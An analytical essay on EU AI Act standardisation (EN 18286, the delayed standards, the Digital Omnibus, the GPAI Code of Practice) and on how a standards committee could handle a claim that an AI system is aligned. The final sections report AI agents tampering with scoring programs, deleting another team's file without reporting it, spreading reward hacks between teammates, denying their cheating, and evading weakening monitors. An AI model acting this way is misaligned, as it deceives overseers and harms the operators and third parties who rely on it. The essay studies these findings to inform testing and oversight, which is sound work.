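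EN 18286 supports compliance mainly with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to have compliant procedures, but must still show separately that its system is accurate and robust. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it announces, "This standard changes everything". EN 18286 was the first text to be finished, probably in part because a committee could write it without agreeing on how to test a model.

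The other standards are very late, as the timetable shows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Commission updates the request after the first deadline passes; the new deadline, August 2025, also passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to finish by the last quarter of 2026 |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286 |
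| 27 July 2026 | A law postponing the high-risk rules takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes applicable as a harmonised standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records the citation of EN 18286. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reported that the other standards were still in development.

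### Postponing the law, and speeding up the vote

The first group of high-risk rules was due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed it by 16 months in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the law's recitals, the European Union (2026) blamed late standards and late national enforcement arrangements for a heavier compliance burden than expected. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates, so the obligations will begin even if JTC 21 is late again.

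Some effects of the delay will last beyond 2027. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules generally apply to a system already on the market only if someone significantly changes its design after the starting date. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

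Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are more cosmetic than real, because they mainly give the EU more time. The first claim is debatable. But the extra months will not by themselves produce a reliable test for robustness, and if missing science is delaying JTC 21, the committee could still lack such a test in December 2027.

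Meanwhile, in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up the drafting by asking JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC also decided that a standard could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

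ISO and IEC also allow a draft to skip a second vote when it has passed its enquiry and needs no technical changes. Postponing the comments is more serious. Suppose a national body finds that a system can pass a proposed robustness test by memorising typical test questions. If enough other countries approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC can publish it with the flaw and leave the objection for a later revision. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but that would depend largely on whether its officials noticed and understood the objection.

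Peter Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, accused the European bodies of abandoning consensus. Brown reported that the global AI standards group had responded by pausing "parallel development", in which it and the Europeans worked on texts together. European countries vote in both systems, but other countries have no vote on European standards that their companies may need to follow.

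The national bodies kept their vote at the enquiry, so the charge of abandoning consensus goes too far. EN 18286 apparently did not use the shortcut, because the project record, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The six delayed drafts will be a better test of whether the committee answers technical objections before or after publication.

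### A code for the most capable models

The AI Act sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and additional duties on "systemic risk" for the most capable ones. Such risks include "loss of control over the model", according to a Commission press release quoted by ICAEW, a British accountancy body. JTC 21's current standards do not cover these duties. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, and MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported that the Commission wanted to test a code of practice first.

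The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission endorsed it. The safety chapter requires a company that signs the Code to write a safety framework, define levels of risk in advance, evaluate its models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets many of its own criteria, but the Code is more specific about hazards. It names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons.

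| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Independent experts, after consultation | Experts who join through national standards bodies |
| Who approves it | EU authorities assess it | National bodies vote, then the Commission decides whether to cite it |
| Legal effect | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Presumption of conformity |

The Code is close to the third view of disputed questions, under which experts decide matters that a consensus committee would find hard to negotiate. The experts took less than a year, whereas more than three years passed between the Commission's first request and the first harmonised standard. The drawback is that objectors cannot vote against the text.

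Withholding the presumption of conformity is sensible while evaluation methods are changing. A company that follows the Code has a good argument that it complies with the law, but the law does not presume that the Code's methods are sufficient. The Commission could later ask for a standard based on the parts of the Code that work.

### Whether a repeatable test is enough

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, offer one of the more detailed defences of writing AI standards now. They accept that AI evaluation is immature and that the same model can give different outputs to the same input. They propose redefining reproducibility so that two laboratories need not obtain identical outputs, but the property they measure should stay stable under controlled variation.

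Suppose a laboratory sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it complies with 12, or 1.2%. A second laboratory finds 20, or 2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The second laboratory then rewords the requests, and the model complies with 150. That change is far too large to be chance, so the original 1.2% reflected the wording of the test as much as the model. Under Bisconti and Galisai's proposed scheme, a provider would first measure a baseline with fixed settings, then vary the conditions to resemble real use, and report the uncertainty. The provider would also publish a list of untested functions and interactions, with a schedule for testing them.

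Their scheme also covers risks for which nobody knows a safe level. In these cases, a standard can require a developer to release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. General AI standards would specify the types of test, and separate documents for medicine, transport or banking would set the pass marks. They acknowledge that "none of these requirements solve AI safety in the abstract."

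The list of untested interactions is a particularly good idea because it would put the unknowns in the documents that assessors have to read. ISO's vibration committee put some of its most important doubts in an informative annex, and European legislators disregarded them.

A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, though. Two laboratories could closely agree on a tractor seat's r.m.s. vibration while researchers still disputed whether r.m.s. predicted back injuries well. An AI test can have the same fault if it measures how a model answers exam questions when the danger is what the model does with access to a company's computers. Staged release also has limits, because it helps mainly with harms that appear early and that the developer can reverse.

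### Who chooses the pass mark

A different objection applies even to tests that work perfectly. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making under the Commission's proposal would happen in standardisation, where private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would make value judgements that the legislators had left open.

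Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are seriously ill. One setting catches 95 of them and sends 990 healthy people for unnecessary tests. A more cautious setting catches 99 but sends 2,970 healthy people. Any competent laboratory can confirm these numbers, but whether finding four more sick patients is worth 1,980 more unnecessary tests is a judgement that depends on how much harm and expense the tests cause, and who bears them.

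Bisconti and Galisai would have people who know the field make this choice in a medical document. That is better than setting one error rate for every industry, but it moves the value judgement to another committee without settling who ought to make it. ISO's hearing-loss standard went further by giving the formula and letting each country choose its own threshold. A European harmonised standard cannot easily do the same, because it is partly meant to let a company sell the same product across the EU.

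The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's working documents. In August the Commission told the group that it held no documents showing who the experts worked for. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the complaint about dominance is correct.

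On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open. The finding does not show that the committee's membership is balanced. Publishing members' affiliations would be an easy way to let others judge that, and it would be hard to object to in a process whose results carry legal weight.

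### Standards at the frontier

Some researchers doubt that ISO or IEC should try to keep up with the newest systems. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, using bias in large language models as a case study. The interviewees respected the established bodies for their procedures and international membership, but described low adoption, unequal participation, and difficulty with contested values and fast-changing technology. ISO/IEC 42001 was among the few international AI standards that companies had begun to use. One interviewee said that some people who write standards treat every problem as one for ISO to solve.

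Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, while newer organisations, such as government AI security institutes and industry groups, should write detailed specifications for leading-edge ones. They chose fairness as their case study because it was a relatively mature subject, but even there they found that ISO and IEC's specification on treating unwanted bias, TS 12791, was not written specifically for language models. One case study is not enough to decide how to handle other risks, but a body that struggles with a mature problem is unlikely to do better with a newer one.

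This division of labour can weaken scrutiny. An industry group can work quickly partly because it does not have to give its critics a vote. If a standard simply refers to the group's test, the members who approve the standard may never examine the choices inside that test. SC 27 had a similar experience when American replacement text for random-number generators brought in Dual_EC_DRBG along with much else.

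The case for dividing the work depends heavily on how quickly AI is improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a system as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The table compares that rate with the time standards work takes.

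| Period | Length | Doublings at one per 3.6 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC enquiry vote | 12 weeks | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| Delay to the first high-risk rules | 16 months | 4.4 | About 22 times |
| ISO/IEC project limit | 36 months | 10 | 1,024 times |

The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and multiplying that by 1,024 gives almost 14 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, so the figures don't apply directly to a system that reads medical scans.

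Even a much slower rate would be a problem for some parts of a standard. A requirement to investigate incidents can stay useful for many generations of models, but a list of known attacks, or a test built around what models could do when the project began, may be out of date before the first vote. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require developers to refresh their test scenarios periodically. A committee could also keep the tests in a separate document with a short stability date, so that it can replace them without reopening the rest of the standard.

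## What each device would do with a claim that an AI system is aligned

Suppose an ISO and IEC committee had to decide what to do with the following claim, invented here as an illustration:

*This system does not act against its operators' intentions, including when it believes it is not being checked.*

A hospital that wanted an AI agent to manage its appointments would want to know whether this claim is true. An agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and its operators are the people who run it. The claim is roughly what researchers mean when they call a system aligned.

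### Why the claim is unsettled

Taken literally, the claim that an AI system is aligned is false for all 20 models in the best-known public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

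The committee would therefore be arguing about a weaker claim, that a system acts against its operators' intentions rarely and without serious harm. A test like Gray Swan's can refute even that claim, because an agent that cheats in most runs has failed, whatever it does elsewhere. A low score is much weaker evidence for the claim, partly because the samples are small. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. A system that never cheated in 125 independent runs could still have a true cheating rate as high as 2.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 240 cheats a day if it did 10,000 tasks a day.

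A low score may also not carry over to other conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so when that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A hospital that ran hundreds of agents together would therefore learn little from a score for one agent working alone. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

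Testers also define and detect cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI used an AI monitor to search its test records and called the results lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cheating. NIST likewise described its cheating figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

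The second half of the claim is the hardest to test. A laboratory could give a system 1,000 tasks with a notice that staff will review every action, and 1,000 similar tasks without the notice. If the system cheated 10 times with the notice and 60 times without it, the claim would fail. If it cheated 10 times in each set, it might behave the same way everywhere, or it might have recognised both sets as tests. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

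Asking the system whether it is aligned does not help much. When AISI tested five leading models on security tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the visible reasoning reflects what the model is doing. AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The report's abstract states that "Alignment is not solved".

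People who accept that these incidents happened still disagree about how serious they are. Cotra, who works on outside evaluations of AI companies, writes that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development. The technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers 3,607 incidents that users reported. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, so most of the data are less alarming than the title. Nobody verified the reports, and users may not notice the worst behaviour. Both sides could be right, because the figures describe harm from the agents people use today, while those who want a slowdown are mostly worried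 about more capable systems.

### Six drafts

Moody's complaint is useful to a drafting committee because an auditor cannot inspect what a system "believes". The committee would have to write about behaviour instead. The wording and numbers below are invented.

| Form | Draft text | Vote needed to publish | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement with a pass mark | "The system shall cheat in no more than 5% of runs of the specified test." | International Standard: two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, at most a quarter of all votes negative | Whether the system passes when someone repeats the test |
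| Requirement to assess and document | "The developer shall assess whether the system acts against its operators' intentions, and shall publish the methods, results and untested conditions." | Same as above | Whether the assessment exists and covers what it should |
| Technical Specification with rival tests | "The developer shall apply test A or test B and report the result." | Two-thirds of participating members' votes | Whether the developer ran a listed test correctly |
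| Informative annex | "Systems that cheat in fewer than 5% of runs are less likely to act against their operators' intentions." | Same as the International Standard that contains it | Nothing, since the annex requires nothing |
| Technical Report | "Researchers disagree about whether tests can show how a system behaves when unchecked." | Simple majority of participating members' votes | Nothing |
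| Exclusion from scope | "This document does not cover whether the system acts against its operators' intentions." | Same as the document whose scope it limits | Nothing on this question |

Countries vote on the whole document, so a country that objects only to the annex or only to the exclusion has to accept it or vote against everything else in the text.

#### A pass mark or a duty to document

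Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate of 4.1% would meet a pass mark of 5%. If the committee required the whole margin of error to be below 5%, the same result would fail, because the margin reaches 7.8%. Choosing between these rules means deciding who bears the risk of a measurement error, and more testing cannot settle that question. A stricter pass mark would require far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system cheats in fewer than one run in 10,000, a laboratory would need about 30,000 runs without any cheating.

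The committee would also have to decide whether to publish the test. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. If the committee did the same, most of the countries voting on the standard could not examine the full test.

A reader of the pass mark would see an agreed number and no sign of the dispute. The worst misuse would be for a regulator to accept the number as proof of alignment. If the European Commission cited such a standard under the AI Act, a system that met it would be presumed to comply. An authority that suspected the system of misbehaving when no one was checking would have to disprove that presumption with no better test than the committee had.

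The duty to document provides less assurance. A developer that had tested only single agents would have to list groups of agents as an untested condition, so a hospital planning to run 200 agents would know what to ask. The auditor could confirm that the list was there but not that the developer's conclusion was right. A regulator might still treat a complete file as evidence that the system was safe, a mistake that is already easy to make with certificates for AI management. Cotra complains that companies' current claims about the risk are too vague to verify or disprove, so the clause should require details such as the number of runs, who carried them out and every serious failure.

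#### Two tests in a Technical Specification

Researchers have already produced candidates for tests A and B. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Efroni chose this method because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. AISI's monitor reads the full record of what a model reasoned and did, so it can catch cheats that nobody planted, but it can also miss some.

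Suppose a system takes the planted shortcut in 1% of runs, while the monitor flags 9% of its runs on other work. The draft calls for one test or the other, so the developer could report only the 1%. ISO's vibration committee gave employers a similar choice when it printed two rules for exposure time. Changing "or" to "and" in the draft would show buyers both numbers, and readers could learn something about the disagreement from the gap between them. A regulator could undo that change by writing only the cheaper test into law.

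Even two tests that agree may miss the behaviour that matters. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an earlier version of the model that later led Gray Swan's ranking misbehaved more often than two of its predecessors. AISI switched off some safeguards and used different tasks from Gray Swan's, so the results do not contradict each other. But a buyer who saw only one result would get a very different impression of OpenAI's models depending on which one it was.

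#### An annex, a report or no mention

The annex is the riskiest of the non-binding forms because it contains a number that a legislator can copy. European law already cites ISO's informative annex on whole-body vibration. The committee could reduce this risk by leaving the 5% figure out of the annex and describing the evidence instead.

A Technical Report could cover the dispute more fully by explaining why some experts trust the tests and others do not. A simple majority could publish it over the objections of members who wanted a more reassuring text. But the committee could not use the report even to recommend that developers keep records of what their agents do. A regulator might cite the report as a reason to do nothing until the experts agree, or a company might print the report's number in a brochure as if it were an endorsement.

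Exclusion gives the reader the least information. A hospital might see that an agent met an international standard for accuracy and security, and assume that someone had also checked whether it followed instructions. A regulator could make the same mistake and accept the standard as sufficient for the whole system. The exclusion would be more defensible if another body had an answer. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not seek to impose requirements. AISI is still working on the question, so a committee that left it to AISI would not yet have an answer.

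### Recording the disagreement

Any of these documents except the bare exclusion could also record who disagreed and why, most simply by printing dissents. For example, a foreword might state that two countries voted against the text because its test covered only single agents. ISO's old type 1 reports did something like this when agreement failed, but a standard that passed could also include dissents.

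Outside reviews of AI companies offer a partial precedent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of Anthropic's own account of the risk. The reviewers disclosed that they had relied only on Anthropic's report and that the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers wrote that they had not changed any conclusions. The disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give the review. But a right to dissent is insecure if the criticized party can withdraw it, so a standard should let dissenters control their own text.

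Printed dissents would also help companies that want to manufacture doubt, as the tobacco industry did over ventilation. The committee could require each dissenter to cite evidence and to state whether the objection concerns the facts or the acceptable level of risk. This would not keep out every bad argument, but readers could tell which kind of objection each dissenter was making.

#### Stating confidence

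The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a more systematic method. Under its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. Where they can, they combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They also have a probability scale, on which "likely" means at least 66%.

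A committee using the IPCC's method would split the alignment claim into parts. It might report "robust evidence, high agreement" that current models sometimes cheat in tests, but "limited evidence, low agreement" that a particular system behaves the same way when unchecked. IPCC authors should not assign a confidence level to something that is poorly understood or that they cannot measure. They should also not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, so an AI committee with no good test should not write "50%".

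Separate ratings show whether few people have studied a question or many have studied it and disagree, which the phrase "no established effect" in the radio-frequency standard does not. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors write down their individual views before any discussion, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. A standards committee could easily do the same, and the spread of those first views would be worth publishing.

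The IPCC's own experience with its scales is mixed. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both*, which examined three IPCC special reports and included interviews with authors, found that they used the scales inconsistently. Some used "very likely" to express their own degree of belief in a finding, while others used it to report a probability from a particular model or study, which they might not fully trust. Time pressure and weak oversight made the inconsistency worse. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, want authors to base their ratings on systematic reviews so that others can trace the reasoning. Systematic reviews would help less with alignment at present, because the studies define cheating in different ways.

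A standards committee that rated "agreement" would also have to state in its document whose agreement it meant. The IPCC assesses agreement among researchers in a large published literature. If the committee instead rated agreement among its own members, and they were all developers, it could report high agreement. Preferably, people who do not sell the systems would do the rating.

#### Naming the findings that would reopen the text

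A confidence rating can go out of date within months, so the document would also need triggers for review, like the price threshold suggested above for DES. For the pass mark, one trigger might be an independent study in which agents cheated at least five times as often under ordinary working conditions as in the specified test. If a committee had published the 5% limit with that clause in October 2026, Vaid's results in November would have been a strong candidate for triggering a review. The committee would then have had to decide whether working in a network counts as an ordinary condition, and would probably have wanted someone to repeat the experiments.

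A second trigger should cover single events. If a system that had passed the test did serious harm against its operators' instructions, the committee should begin reviewing the standard without waiting for a study of how often this happens. During the review, it could put a notice on the standard's catalogue page to warn buyers and regulators about the problem.

### Whether to wait for a valid test

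Some people would object that there should be no standard for this claim until a test works. They would argue that developers will train their systems to pass whatever test the committee chooses, regulators will copy it, and a published number will make the question look settled. On this view, a bad standard is worse than none, because without one the hospital at least knows that nobody has checked.

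Cotra's argument supports much of this. The field lacks a shared understanding of the current risk, what companies are doing about it, and how well their methods work. Cotra calls this understanding a basic prerequisite for discussing safety standards. The priority should therefore be to produce and publish evidence rather than to verify companies' existing claims. Public evidence would let competitors learn from one another's methods, bring in scientists who do not profit from faster development, and make the evaluators easier to judge.

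But Cotra also expects the industry to eventually need shared, internationally enforced technical standards. The reply to the objection is that a standard can help produce the missing evidence. Companies can be required to publish their methods, failures and untested conditions even if no valid test exists. Companies are already deploying agents, so waiting leaves each one to decide what to disclose.

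The objection holds against the pass mark and an annex with a number in it. It is much weaker against the duty to document, provided the committee states next to the requirement, not in an annex, that meeting it does not show the system is aligned. Companies might still disclose as little as they could, and an auditor would need access to the underlying records to notice.

A committee could go further and state that no accepted method exists for showing how a system behaves when unchecked, and that nobody may therefore claim conformity on that point. This would make the lack of a test a formal finding that buyers could not overlook. Developers would have good reason to oppose it, and blocking it would take a smaller share of the votes in an International Standard than in a Technical Specification.
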